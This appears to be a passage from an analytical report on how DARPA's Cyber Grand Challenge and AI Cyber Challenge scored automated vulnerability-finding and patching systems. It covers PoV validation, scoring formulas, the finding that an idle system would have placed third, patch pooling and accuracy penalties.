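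Repetition also helps detect crashes that depend on chance. If an input crashes a program in one run out of 20, a single test will miss the crash 95% of the time, but 100 independent runs will show it at least once more than 99% of the time. A referee can safely run a PoV many times, because a sound program should not crash however often it runs. Repeated testing is harder for the competing system, which may have thousands of candidate inputs and has to pay for the computing time.

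A flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, caused a different kind of mismatch. It was an integer overflow, which happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside for it. The C standard does not define what happens next if the number's type allows negative values. The program may carry on with a wrong number and do no visible damage for some time.

AddressSanitizer, the sanitizer programmers use most often for C, detects improper use of memory but not wrong numbers. A system that ran the right input with only AddressSanitizer would therefore have had no sign that it had found anything. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the overflow as soon as it happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only Trail of Bits's system handled this flaw successfully.

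AIxCC's *CVE 2024 1580* explains that this flaw already existed in dav1d and that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, had made it public. The challenge used dav1d as it stood immediately before the repair. The organisers wanted to know whether the machines could find the flaw again.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, one team deliberately planted a flaw that could be triggered on the computers and simulators people commonly use to analyse software, but not on the competition's hardware. Price and colleagues recount that the team added a simple buffer overflow to most of its replacement binaries, where its opponents were sure to find it. One processor instruction gave different results on the final's hardware, so the program could not reach the overflow there. Several opponents used their attempts on PoVs for this decoy. The referee was right to fail those PoVs,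 because an attacker could not have exploited the flaw on that hardware either.

### What a working PoV leaves open

A working PoV proves that the software misbehaves on a particular input under the referee's conditions, but a maintainer needs to know more before deciding what to do about it.

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) does not always show how serious a flaw is. The Cyber Grand Challenge final partly addressed this, because a Type 1 PoV showed a degree of control that a plain crash does not. In AIxCC, very different flaws produced the same kind of result. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* describes a challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. One of its flaws was an accidental path traversal, which lets a crafted file direct the software to folders that should be off limits. Another was a backdoor, added by the organisers, that crashed the library when it read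 a certain kind of Excel file. A PoV for either could earn at most two points, the same maximum as for a flaw that only made a program slow.

A PoV also does not show whether an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use. The path traversal in Apache POI was a real mistake, but the organisers had to modify the code slightly to suit the competition's harness, so the software in the contest differed slightly from the version people use.

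Harnesses can also be more restrictive than real use. Galloway (2024), a security engineer working with Project Zero, first found the dav1d flaw after noticing that dav1d's own harness limited video frames to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Many users of dav1d had no such limit, and on 64-bit computers the program did not set one by default. The overflow appeared with the limit removed and with multithreaded fuzzing and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer switched on. Until then, no input to that harness could have proved the flaw, although a video file could have triggered it on a user's computer. Galloway also found that the harness always left one setting at zero, so it would have missed any flaw that needed another value.

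A program may crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, the organisers' account of the systemd challenge, describes a double free, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Either release might be the wrong one. The mistake was in shared code for managing memory, and at least three other harnesses could trigger the same flaw. In a fourth, it set off one of the program's internal checks. A maintainer who received these PoVs could easily mistake them for separate problems, and a repair at the point of one crash might not prevent the others.

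Some flaws never cause a crash, and fuzzing can't produce a PoV for them unless someone first defines the forbidden behaviour in a way that a machine can detect. Sanitizers do this for certain errors, and the secret page did it for stolen data. Permission errors are harder to define in general because the rules about who may read what differ from one program to the next. If a hospital's software lets a receptionist read a surgeon's private notes, it has read a valid file and sent it to a valid user. A referee would need that program's rules to detect the error.

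Finally, the lack of a PoV is weak evidence that software is safe. Each service's author in the Cyber Grand Challenge final had to supply a PoV for every planted flaw, so all 82 services were provably flawed. The seven systems proved flaws in only 20 of them, so judging by their results would have missed the flaws in the other 62.

One flaw can prevent a system from finding others. Zhang and colleagues describe a harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, through which the organisers had made six flaws reachable. Four made the program run too long and two used up its memory. When a fuzzer triggered one of the easier flaws, the program stalled, and repeated stalls kept the fuzzer from reaching two of the others. The crash reports did not help to separate the flaws, because timeouts look much alike. A system could have repaired the easy flaw in its own copy of the program and continued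 searching, but none of the finalists tried this, and together they found very few of the six.

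## Testing replacement binaries in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and what broken functionality cost

To judge a PoV, the referee only had to check whether a program failed. Judging a replacement binary took more work, because the referee had to check that attacks no longer succeeded and that the service still worked correctly at close to its original speed. The referee's only description of how the service should work was a set of tests the service's author supplied.

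### Tests that serve as a specification

DARPA called these functionality tests service polls. In each poll, the referee opened one network connection to the service, held one conversation with it and recorded a pass or a fail. A service could also fail by answering too slowly. For the qualifier, DARPA promised at least 1,000 polls of every replacement binary, all produced by the author's generator.

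DARPA's *Understanding Poll Generators* explains how to write such a generator, with the palindrome detector as an example. The author draws up a map of the steps a conversation can take, gives each path a probability, and writes a few lines of code for each step. The generator then follows the map at random, noting what to send and what reply to expect. For the palindrome detector it works like this:

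1. Expect the greeting "Welcome to Palindrome Finder".
2. Expect a request for a word. One time in ten, end the conversation here.
3. One time in five, choose up to 16 random letters and digits, send them followed by the same characters in reverse, and expect the answer yes. Otherwise, send between 2 and 32 random characters that do not form a palindrome, and expect the answer no.
4. Go back to step 2.

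With these settings, an average conversation tests nine words. The generator selects each word to fit a given answer, so the right answer is already known. If a service used the page of secret data in normal operation, the generator also received a copy of the page so that it could predict replies that depended on that data.

The polls were meant to be new each time, so that a replacement binary could not pass by storing old answers. Authors could deliberately repeat a few, because a system might launch the same PoV several times in a round, and if no polls repeated, its opponents could have recognised the attack by its repetition.

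Such a test suite specifies only the behaviour that the generator tests. The generator in DARPA's guide always joins some characters to their mirror image, so it produces only palindromes with an even number of characters and never tests one like "level". Its words are at most 32 characters long, although the detector has room for 64. A replacement binary could reject every odd-length palindrome, ignore everything after the first 33 bytes, and still pass every poll.

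Before the contest began, DARPA required each service's author to supply a repaired version that passed the same tests as the original and resisted all of the author's PoVs. This ensured that every service had at least one acceptable repair.

### How the referee calculated availability

Both the qualifier and the final used the same basic formula:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured how well the service still worked, security measured how well it resisted attack, and evaluation measured whether the system's own PoVs succeeded. Price and colleagues multiplied the three parts so that a system could not win by excelling at only one, and a zero in any part made the whole score zero. The referee calculated one such score for each service in the qualifier, and one for each service in each round of the final, then added them up.

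Availability was itself the lower of two scores:

availability = min(performance, functionality)

A replacement binary that took twice as long as it should scored zero for performance, and therefore zero overall, even if it passed every test. One that failed every test also scored zero overall, however fast it was.

The functionality score fell faster than the share of tests passed, so a binary that failed a tenth of its tests lost more than a tenth of that score. The organisers chose this steep curve to separate the better systems from one another.

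For performance, the referee compared the resources that the replacement used with those of a reference version. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave competitors approximate formulas for their own testing:

time overhead = (replacement's processor time ÷ reference's processor time) − 1

memory overhead = ½ × (ratio of peak memory + ratio of page faults) − 1

file size overhead = (replacement's file size ÷ reference's file size) − 1

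A page is a fixed-size block of memory, and the page faults counted here show roughly how often the operating system had to give the program another page. Time and memory were totals over all the tests. The referee took the largest of the time overhead, the memory overhead and a quarter of the file size overhead. If a replacement binary used 8% more time and 4% more memory, and its file was 60% larger, the three figures would be 8%, 4% and 15%, so the referee would use 15%.

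In the qualifier, an overhead of up to 10% did not reduce the performance score, and for file size this meant growth of up to 40%. Beyond that the score fell steeply, reaching zero at an overhead of 100%. The final allowed only 5%, or 20% for file size, which Price and colleagues say was closer to what industry required of security products. The final also counted any increase in the time clients waited for the service, so that a team could not hide a slow defence in its network filter.

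Price and colleagues describe these limits as relative to the original binary, but according to DARPA's published answers to competitors, they were relative to the human expert's repaired version. That comparison is fairer to the systems when a proper repair takes extra time or memory.

The small size of the services made the limits harder to meet. If a service uses only ten pages of memory, one more page is a 10% overhead, twice the 5% allowed in the final. The organisers therefore padded the programs with an unnecessary PDF document and a calculation that ran over it. Teams that discovered the padding during testing could remove it and use the saved space and time for their defences. Many replacement binaries in the final used fewer resources than the originals, so a patch could score well on performance without being small or precise.

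### Measuring security in the qualifier

In the qualifier, the referee attacked every replacement binary with the author's PoVs and with those from rival systems. If R is the share of the author's PoVs that the binary stopped, and C is 1 if it stopped all the rivals' PoVs and 0 otherwise, then

security = 1 + ½ × (R + C),

except that security was 0 if R was 0, a safeguard against fake teams. A binary that stopped one of the author's two PoVs and everything from rivals scored 1 + ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 1.75. If even one rival's PoV got through, it scored 1.25.

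Evaluation was 2 if the system's own PoV worked on the original program and 1 if it did not. Price and colleagues work through four kinds of system, assuming that any replacement binary keeps its full functionality and speed:

| What the system did | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the program and proved a flaw | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Repaired the program only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
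| Proved a flaw only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Returned the original program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A system could not earn anything in the qualifier without a repair that stopped at least one known attack. That changed in the final.

### Why an untouched service scored well in the final

In each round of the final, a service's security score was 1 if any rival attacked it successfully and 2 if none did. A flawed service that nobody exploited therefore scored the same for security as a repaired one. The organisers did not use the service authors' PoVs for scoring because they expected systems to keep changing their binaries in response to attacks, and thought those PoVs would probably stop working after the first round.

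Evaluation now depended on how many of the six opponents a system exploited:

evaluation = 1 + (opponents exploited ÷ 6)

A service went offline for a round while its owner installed a replacement, and its availability for that round counted as zero. The table shows what one service could earn in one round if no rival exploited it and its owner did not exploit any rival's copy.

| State of the service | Availability × security × evaluation | Points |
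|---|---|---|
| Original binary left alone | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Replacement running at 90% availability | 0.9 × 2 × 1 | 1.8 |
| Replacement being installed | 0 × 2 × 1 | 0 |

Over 15 rounds, for example, a service that kept its original binary earned 30 points. A replacement could start running in the fourth round at the earliest, after a round offline. Over the 15 rounds, the service earned 28 points if the replacement worked perfectly and 25.6 if the replacement had 90% availability.

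An original binary under successful attack earned 1 point per round. A replacement that stopped the attack scored higher as long as its availability stayed above 50%. A patch that reduced availability could therefore still raise a team's score, but only for services that rivals could exploit.

### A system that did nothing

DARPA published the raw data from the final, including every system's score after each round and the result of every PoV. These files make it possible to estimate what a system would have scored if it had submitted nothing. DARPA multiplied scores by 100 for the official totals, so an idle system would have received 200 points per round for each service that nobody exploited. The estimate lowers this to 100 points if a PoV for that service succeeded against any finalist in that round, on the assumption that it would also have worked against the unmodified original.

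The total comes to 258,500 points:

| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Estimate for a system that did nothing* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

The idle system would have come third, ahead of five of the seven finalists. Third place carried a prize of $750,000.

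The calculation assumes that the organisers' scores and PoV results are correct. It may also leave the idle system with points it should have lost, because a PoV that failed against every finalist might have succeeded against an unpatched service. If all the rivals had already patched their copies, the data would show no successful attack.

Team Shellphish, which grew out of a security lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and built Mechanical Phish, made a stricter estimate in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017). The team assumed that once a PoV for a service had succeeded against anyone, it would succeed against the idle system in every later round. The total fell only to 255,678, still enough for third place. The team also doubted that rivals' patches had hidden many working PoVs, since Mayhem's makers had patched only ten services.

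Mayhem's scores provide a rough check on the method. The system stopped functioning properly during the match and made its last successful attack in round 49. In 24 of the last 25 rounds, its score exactly matched the first estimate for a system doing nothing.

The same data show why patches gained so few points. Counting each service once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 chances to defend a service. By the first estimate, rivals would have exploited the idle system on 259 of them, or 18%, so even perfect patches could have saved it at most 25,900 points. The downtime from installing one patch for each of the 82 services could take away up to 16,400 points, before counting any slowdown or broken functionality.

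Broken functions, slow replacements and installation time all reduced a finalist's availability score, while successful attacks by rivals reduced its security score. At least one team also wrote PoVs meant to slow its rivals' services. A finalist's total does not show how much it lost to each of these causes. The referee gave each system more detail during the match, and DARPA's *Event FAQ* lists separate percentages for tests that passed, timed out, failed to connect or failed because the service behaved wrongly.

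### What the patches cost Mechanical Phish

Team Shellphish published the fullest account of one system's losses. Its system, Mechanical Phish, generated patches for 78 of the 82 services. It had to withdraw ten because they broke the service and another seven because they made it too slow. These 17 were 22% of the patches, while the team had expected less than 2% from its tests on programs from the qualifier.

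Mechanical Phish applied general defences to the whole binary rather than looking for the particular mistake in each service. One defence scrambled each return address on the stack with a random number and unscrambled it just before use. An attacker who overwrote the address, as the 128 As do in the palindrome detector, could then no longer choose where the processor went next. But this defence could also break a working program, because the added code had to unscramble the address at every point where a function could end. If the system missed one, the processor would jump to a scrambled address and the program would crash on an ordinary request. Mechanical Phish left alone any function whose start and end points it had trouble finding. The team did not say which of its changes caused the ten failures.

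The performance limits also encouraged risk. Mechanical Phish could build three versions of each patched program. The fastest had undergone the most rewriting and was the most likely to be broken, while the slowest was the least likely. The system preferred the fastest version it could build.

Mechanical Phish did little to catch the mistakes before submission. Encouraged by its earlier results, the team had dropped thorough testing during the match. The system checked only that each new binary did not crash on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or a blank line, so a binary that answered every real request wrongly could still pass.

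Systems also lost points while their services were offline for replacements to be installed. Mechanical Phish submitted replacements 107 times, including some accidental repeats caused by a timing bug, and lost about 17,000 points to this downtime. In the third round, when the first replacements could be installed, it scored 850 points, compared with the 2,600 an idle system would have scored.

The patches did provide some protection. Rivals exploited Mechanical Phish on 12 services, the fewest of any finalist. But Team Shellphish estimated that the system would have scored 12,613 more points if it had launched the same attacks and installed no patches. That estimate is the points lost to bad patches and time offline, minus the points saved by preventing attacks.

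### Other finalists

Price and colleagues report that at least two teams seriously slowed their own services with flawed replacement binaries. They describe another system that left broken replacements running even after the referee had reported zero availability. In a last-minute change, its makers had removed the code that responded to such reports.

Xandra rewrote binaries without such heavy losses. *Xandra* (2018), an article by the system's makers, reports that Xandra came first in security and second in availability. *Zipr*, a paper on the tool that rewrote its binaries, says that the system stayed within the final's limits on file size, processor time and memory. Yet Xandra finished only 3,536 points above the estimated score for an idle system, so good patches brought a small advantage at best.

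Mayhem won with a different balance across the three parts of DARPA's score. It ranked first of seven for availability but only sixth for both defence and attack. It installed few patches and spent much of the match idle, both of which kept its services online, so its availability ranking is not evidence that it wrote the best patches.

### Was the patch or the measurement at fault?

Finalists lost some availability for reasons unrelated to patches. Team Shellphish compared their scores in the first round of each service, when every system was still running the same original binary. The scores should have been equal, but they ranged from an average of 98.24% for Mechanical Phish to 99.85% for Jima. A difference of this size could affect the rankings, because only 0.4% to 1.7% of the total score separated neighbouring teams between third and sixth place.

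A larger problem began in round 39. After Mechanical Phish replaced one service, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The system treated those patches as bad and withdrew them, which took the services offline. Over rounds 40 to 42, it scored 3,808 points, compared with 8,700 for an idle system. That difference of 4,892 points is larger than the gap between the two at the end of the match.

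Team Shellphish regarded this as interference between measurements and heard of similar trouble from two other teams. Price and colleagues appear to describe the same kind of event, without naming the team. They call it a self-inflicted denial of service, in which one service used so much of the processor that others on the same computer slowed down. DARPA had told competitors before the final that contention for shared resources was a realistic part of the contest.

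Both explanations may be correct. Defenders have to worry about one program slowing down others, so it was reasonable to deduct points for the slowdown. But Mechanical Phish wrongly treated the low scores on the other services as evidence that their patches were bad.

The organisers and Team Shellphish agreed more closely about the scoring rules. The team complained that DARPA had not disclosed exactly how the final would penalise extra overhead. DARPA had published the allowances and let teams test their binaries in practice matches, but withheld some details to discourage them from gaming the measurements. Price and colleagues concede that this created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalties incorrectly.

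They defend taking a service offline for a round as an imitation of real operations, where downtime is costly and people rarely tolerate it. Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, also considers the choice of whether to patch realistic. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), he says that the systems' builders had to reproduce an expert's judgement about when a patch would do more harm than good. However, the contest exaggerated the effect of downtime. A service was in play for about 17 rounds on average, so one installation took it offline for about 6% of that time. Five minutes offline would matter far less to a service that runs for years.

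The good result for an idle system could suggest that the final rewarded the wrong behaviour, but it also reflects how hard the task was. The finalists proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services. Had attacks succeeded more often, an idle system would have scored much lower. Price and colleagues say that attacking the services with the service authors' PoVs, as in the qualifier, might have given teams more reason to patch and better shown what their systems could do.

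Rivals' attacks were a weak substitute for testing the replacement binaries. Systems could inspect their opponents' replacements, but the organisers found no case in which one exploited a flaw that a patch had accidentally introduced. Few teams may have looked hard for such flaws. Team Shellphish did not dare run its heavier analysis on opponents' binaries, which could contain code designed to crash or stall the tools, and it knew of no team that did. Nobody exploited 62 of the services, so the final produced no evidence about whether any replacement for them had removed the flaw.

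## Checking source patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AIxCC organisers pooled the PoVs from all seven finalists with their own. A patch earned credit for repairing a flaw only if it stopped every input in the pool that triggered that flaw. In the earlier Cyber Grand Challenge final, a replacement binary faced only the attacks that rivals chose to launch.

### From submission to verdict

To submit a patch in the final, a system sent a diff and the name of the challenge. It did not have to identify the flaw, so the referee worked that out by testing. DARPA set out the checks in this order:

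1. The referee applies the diff to the challenge's source code. If the challenge is built around a proposed change, the referee makes that change first.
2. It builds the patched software and the harness.
3. It runs all the available functionality tests.
4. After the challenge's deadline, it runs the PoVs from every team and from the organisers on the patched software.
5. After the round, the organisers review the patches for quality and integrity.

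The first two steps catch basic mistakes. A diff normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where it belongs, and a tool cannot place the edit if those lines do not match the source. If a patch uses a variable that does not exist, the program will not compile.

The functionality tests could include a project's own public tests and others that the organisers had written for the challenge. DARPA told teams that a system might receive no standard way to run the tests, so some might first be run on a patch when the referee checked it. A patch had to pass every test, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had given partial credit to a repair that broke a few functions. The earlier contest had also deducted points for slowness, but AIxCC did not. DARPA considered recognising patches that had little effect on speed, but only with an honour outside the scoring. A patch that made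 a program much slower could therefore earn full marks, as long as no test or PoV timed out.

During a challenge, a system could query the referee to check whether its patch had passed the automatic checks so far. If the patch failed the functionality tests, the system could send a corrected one without harming its accuracy score. DARPA compared this to ordinary software development, where programmers often revise a contribution after it fails a project's automatic tests. The referee could not give a final result for the PoVs before the deadline, because rivals could submit new ones until then. According to Zhang and colleagues, the deadline was 12 hours after the start for a search of a whole project and six hours for a proposed change.

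The referee tested each patch separately on the original software, even when several came from the same system. Two patches that passed might still edit the same lines in incompatible ways, and a maintainer who wanted both would have to reconcile them.

It is unclear how much of the checking people did. lkmidas says the organisers assessed patches against the PoVs manually, while DARPA's guide describes automatic verification followed by reviews that could include people. The rules forbade patches that merely hid a flaw, and identifying these often takes judgement, unlike running the PoV inputs.

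### Every known input for a flaw

DARPA called the different inputs that trigger one flaw variant PoVs. Its guide gives an example in which four teams, A to D, submit seven PoVs for one challenge and the challenge's authors (CA) supply three more:

| Flaw | Input from the authors | Inputs from the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | CA-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1 |
| Vuln-2 | CA-2 | A-2 |
| Vuln-3 | CA-3 | D-2 |
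| Vuln-4 | none | C-1 |

Suppose team A's system writes a patch for Vuln-2 and has only its own input, A-2, to test it with. The patch counts as a repair only if the patched program no longer crashes on either A-2 or CA-2. If the program still crashes on CA-2, the patch scores nothing for Vuln-2.

This test could be stricter for some vulnerabilities than for others. In the example, a patch for Vuln-1 has to stop five inputs from four sources. Only one team found Vuln-4, and the authors had no PoV for it, as could happen with a real flaw that nobody had planted. Any patch for Vuln-4 that stops C-1 and passes the functionality tests will therefore count as a repair.

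The palindrome detector shows how a patch for one team's input can fail on another's. Suppose team A crashes it with 128 As, and team A's system adds a rule that rejects any message of exactly 128 bytes. That input no longer causes a crash, and the program still gives the right answer for "level". But team B's input is 100 Bs, which also overflows the 64-byte space, and the new rule doesn't reject it. A patch that makes the program read at most 64 bytes stops both crashes.

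The double free in systemd's shared memory code was also easy to patch incompletely. AIxCC explains that the function that releases the memory should also have cleared the variable holding its address. A system could stop one crash by clearing the variable where its own PoV crashed the program, but an input to another harness might still cause a crash. The organisers considered a patch correct only if it repaired the shared function.

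In *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits welcomed the rule because it rewarded patches that fixed the root cause over those that filtered out one particular input. Competition also gave teams a reason to look for inputs that patches might not handle. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, the team's system tested PoVs against existing patches and submitted ones that might break rivals' patches.

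The scoring did little to encourage building a large pool, though. A second PoV for the same flaw earned no extra points, and Zhang and colleagues found that all seven systems tried to remove duplicates before submitting. Their accuracy figures imply that the systems earned credit for 203 PoVs in total, with no system credited twice for one flaw. By their count, the systems found 25 real flaws in addition to the 54 planted ones, so on average between two and three systems proved each flaw.

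### Deciding which inputs belong to one flaw

Pooling inputs works only if the organisers know which flaw each input triggers. If they treat two flaws as one, a patch that fully repairs the first will fail because inputs for the second still crash the program. If they treat one flaw as two, a patch that stops only some of its inputs may earn credit for a complete repair.

In the semifinal, systems named a commit with each proof of vulnerability, and DARPA used that commit to identify the flaw. The final had no such label, so DARPA combined several methods, including crash signatures and reference patches.

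A crash signature summarizes how the program failed. It usually contains the kind of error and the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. Two PoVs with the same signature probably trigger the same flaw, but one flaw can crash the program in several places, and neighbouring flaws can cause crashes that look alike.

The second method uses the organisers' repairs. Suppose a program has two planted flaws and the teams have submitted three PoVs. The referee installs the repair for the first flaw and runs all three. Two no longer crash the program, so they trigger that flaw, even if their stack traces differ. The third stops crashing it only with the repair for the second flaw.

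This method has limits too. An input that triggers one flaw may trigger another once the first is repaired. The organisers also had no reference patch at the start for real flaws they did not know about. DARPA therefore settled the list of flaws in each challenge after the round, using the teams' results as well as its own PoVs and patches.

The competing systems also had to group PoVs to avoid submitting the same finding repeatedly. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes a system that discarded PoVs whose stack traces it had already seen, grouped those with similar traces, and then merged groups if one patch stopped all their PoVs. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* reports that many duplicates remained despite the organisers' attempts to filter them out.

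The opposite mistake was easy to make in a challenge that used shadowsocks-libev, a small program that relays internet traffic in encrypted form. DARPA's *rabbit fix* describes several flaws planted in json_parse_ex, a function that reads settings written in JSON. Each flaw made the program read one byte past the end of a reserved block of memory. Zhang and colleagues count five flaws, which they say differed only by line number.

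Some systems grouped crashes by the function where they occurred or by general similarity, and so treated the five flaws as one. Such a system might submit a single PoV and discard the inputs that proved the other four. Grouping by line number would have separated these flaws, but it can also split one flaw into several when it causes crashes on different lines, so no fixed level of detail works for every program.

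The resemblance helped three systems repair shadowsocks flaws for which they had no PoV, although two of the three normally needed a PoV to write a patch. After finding the mistake in one place, the systems corrected the same pattern throughout the function.

### Choosing which patches count

One patch can repair several flaws, so a system's patches may overlap. Without a limit, a system could earn points repeatedly by repairing the same flaw in slightly different ways, and a maintainer would have to read every version. The organisers therefore chose which of each system's patches to score.

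Zhang and colleagues describe the choice as a search for the smallest set of patches that covers all the repaired flaws. If there is more than one such set, the organisers prefer specific patches, meaning those that repair fewer flaws. Suppose a system submits three:

- P repairs flaws 1 and 2.
- Q repairs flaws 2 and 3.
- R repairs flaw 3.

No patch repairs all three flaws, so the set needs at least two. It must include P, because only P repairs flaw 1. Either Q or R can complete the set, and R is more specific, so P and R score. Q counts against the system's accuracy even though it works. If two patches repair exactly the same flaw, the organisers score the later one, which lets a system improve on an earlier patch.

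DARPA's guide lists the priorities in a different order, with specificity first and the smallest set of patches second. The order affects the score when a system submits one patch that repairs flaws 1 and 2 together and two more that repair them separately. The smallest set contains only the combined patch, which scores once. Putting specificity first selects the two separate patches instead, which together score about twice as much.

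Under either rule, a system that repaired all five shadowsocks flaws with a single patch earned points for only one patch. A maintainer might well prefer that patch to five separate ones, since the mistake was the same each time. One finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, deliberately wrote "super patches" that repaired several flaws at once. Only four of its patches counted because of a bug in its submission software, so its results provide little evidence of how well the strategy worked.

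### Patching a flaw without proving it

In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before patching it. To enforce this, the referee returned the flaw's identifier with each accepted PoV, and DARPA required the system to submit that identifier with the patch. The organisers tested the patch for that flaw only, using private functionality tests and inputs that reached the vulnerable code. The system received feedback on whether its patch had applied and built, but not on whether it had worked.

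In the final, a system could submit a patch without a proof of vulnerability and earn the same points as for any other patch, provided that a rival or the organisers had an input that triggered the mistake. This helped because a mistake can be easier to see in source code than to trigger. A reader of the palindrome detector's source, for example, could notice that it reads 128 bytes into a space for 64. In a large program, the same mistake might be behind layers of other code, and building an input that reaches it could take hours.

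Without its own crashing input, however, the system could not test whether its patch worked, or even whether the flaw existed. If nobody had a PoV for the flaw, the patch stopped no known crash, and the referee counted it as inaccurate even if the flaw was real and the repair was correct. A patch submitted without a PoV also missed the bonus for pairing the two.

The finalists judged this risk differently. Before the results were known, Trail of Bits used interviews to compare their strategies. It reported that its own system and those of Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted patches without PoVs, and that Team Atlanta had disabled its system's ability to do so before the final. Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for each one confirmed with a PoV.

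Zhang and colleagues found that three systems attempted patches without a PoV, and all three delayed submitting them in case a PoV turned up. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and factored in how well its earlier patches had done. The system from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

These three systems also had the lowest patch accuracy. The organisers counted about 20 of Theori's 63 patches as accurate, 14 of Fuzzing Brain's 60 and one of Lacrosse's three, while Team Atlanta had 31 of 37. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the inaccurate patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of patches on one or two challenges, so the lack of PoVs may not be the main cause. They suspect that these systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Some of the patches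 may therefore have worked but not been selected.

The approach produced some useful repairs. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported 11 patches for real flaws, three of them without a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

### How many flaws the systems found and patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Carney, the programme's manager, had announced the results with slides that showed the same numbers of flaws found and patched, but out of 70 planted flaws (77% and 61%). DARPA later reviewed the total and reduced it to 63.

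One sentence in the corrected announcement still gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched. The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and about 80% of the 54 they found.

Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws. They do not state how many the finalists patched, but the number follows from their comparison with two existing patching tools. Those tools, which received working PoVs and had no competition to manage, patched 36 of the flaws between them. The finalists failed to patch nine of the 36 but patched 16 others:

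36 − 9 + 16 = 43,

which agrees with DARPA.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The share of planted flaws that the systems patched rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68% in the final, mostly because they found many more of them. They were only moderately more likely to patch a flaw once they had found it. The two events used different software, budgets and rules, so the table does not measure how much the systems themselves improved.

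Sources differ more on the number of real flaws. DARPA announced 18 flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched.

These totals combine the work of seven systems, and no single system came close to patching 68% of the planted flaws. Team Atlanta won with 43 credited PoVs and about 31 accurate patches, a count that includes any patches for real flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), which finished second, reported finding 28 flaws and applying 19 patches.

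## False reports in the AI Cyber Challenge and the penalty for them

The totals of flaws found and patched in the AIxCC final don't include the systems' wrong submissions. The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues took from the competition database imply that the seven systems submitted 38 PoVs and 103 patches that counted against them. The organisers reduced a system's score for a challenge as its share of wrong submissions grew, very slightly at first and then more steeply.

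### What each submission was worth

| Submission | Maximum points | Maximum at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on a supplied vulnerability report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle linking a system's findings | 7 | No time reduction of its own |

DARPA (2025) announced that patching would count three times as much as finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain the point values by how much developer time each type of submission saves. A patch fixes the flaw, a PoV only proves that the flaw exists, and a verdict only establishes whether someone else's report deserves attention.

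The value of a PoV, patch or verdict fell steadily to half by the deadline. For a verdict, this decline began when the organisers sent out the report, so a report's late arrival in the challenge did not reduce the value of the verdict on it.

In a bundle, a system stated that a PoV, a patch and a supplied report, or any two of them, concerned the same flaw. DARPA valued a bundle at

½ × (PoV value + patch value) + b,

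where the first part counted only if the bundle contained both a PoV and a patch. The bonus b was 3 points for linking both to a supplied report, 2 for linking only a patch to one, 1 for linking only a PoV to one, and 0 if the bundle contained no report. Systems could revise or delete their bundles until the deadline.

If any link was wrong, the organisers subtracted the bundle's value instead of adding it. Zhang and colleagues put the largest possible loss at 7 points, but DARPA's guide sets b to zero for a bundle with a wrong link, which would limit the loss to 4.

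### The accuracy multiplier

After adding up a system's points for a challenge, the organisers multiplied the total by

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together.

| Share of accurate submissions, r | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 0.4 | 0.8704 | 12.96% |
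| 0.25 | 0.6836 | 31.64% |
| 0.1 | 0.3439 | 65.61% |

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny when few submissions are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, for example, the penalty is one tenth to the fourth power, or one ten-thousandth. DARPA wanted the multiplier to reward accuracy and discourage systems from submitting guesses to see which ones the referee accepted.

The rules sorted submissions as follows:

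| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | Reproduces a crash and scores | Does not reproduce a crash | Duplicates another valid PoV from the same system, or shows only a problem in the harness |
| Patch | Scores | Does not apply or build, repairs no known flaw, or loses out to another of the system's patches | Builds but fails the functionality tests |
| Verdict | Is the system's last on that report, and right | Is wrong, or gives way to a later verdict | |
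| Bundle | Is correct and scores | Is wrong or a duplicate when the challenge closes | |

Submissions in the wrong format, and ones that the server mishandled, also had no effect on accuracy.

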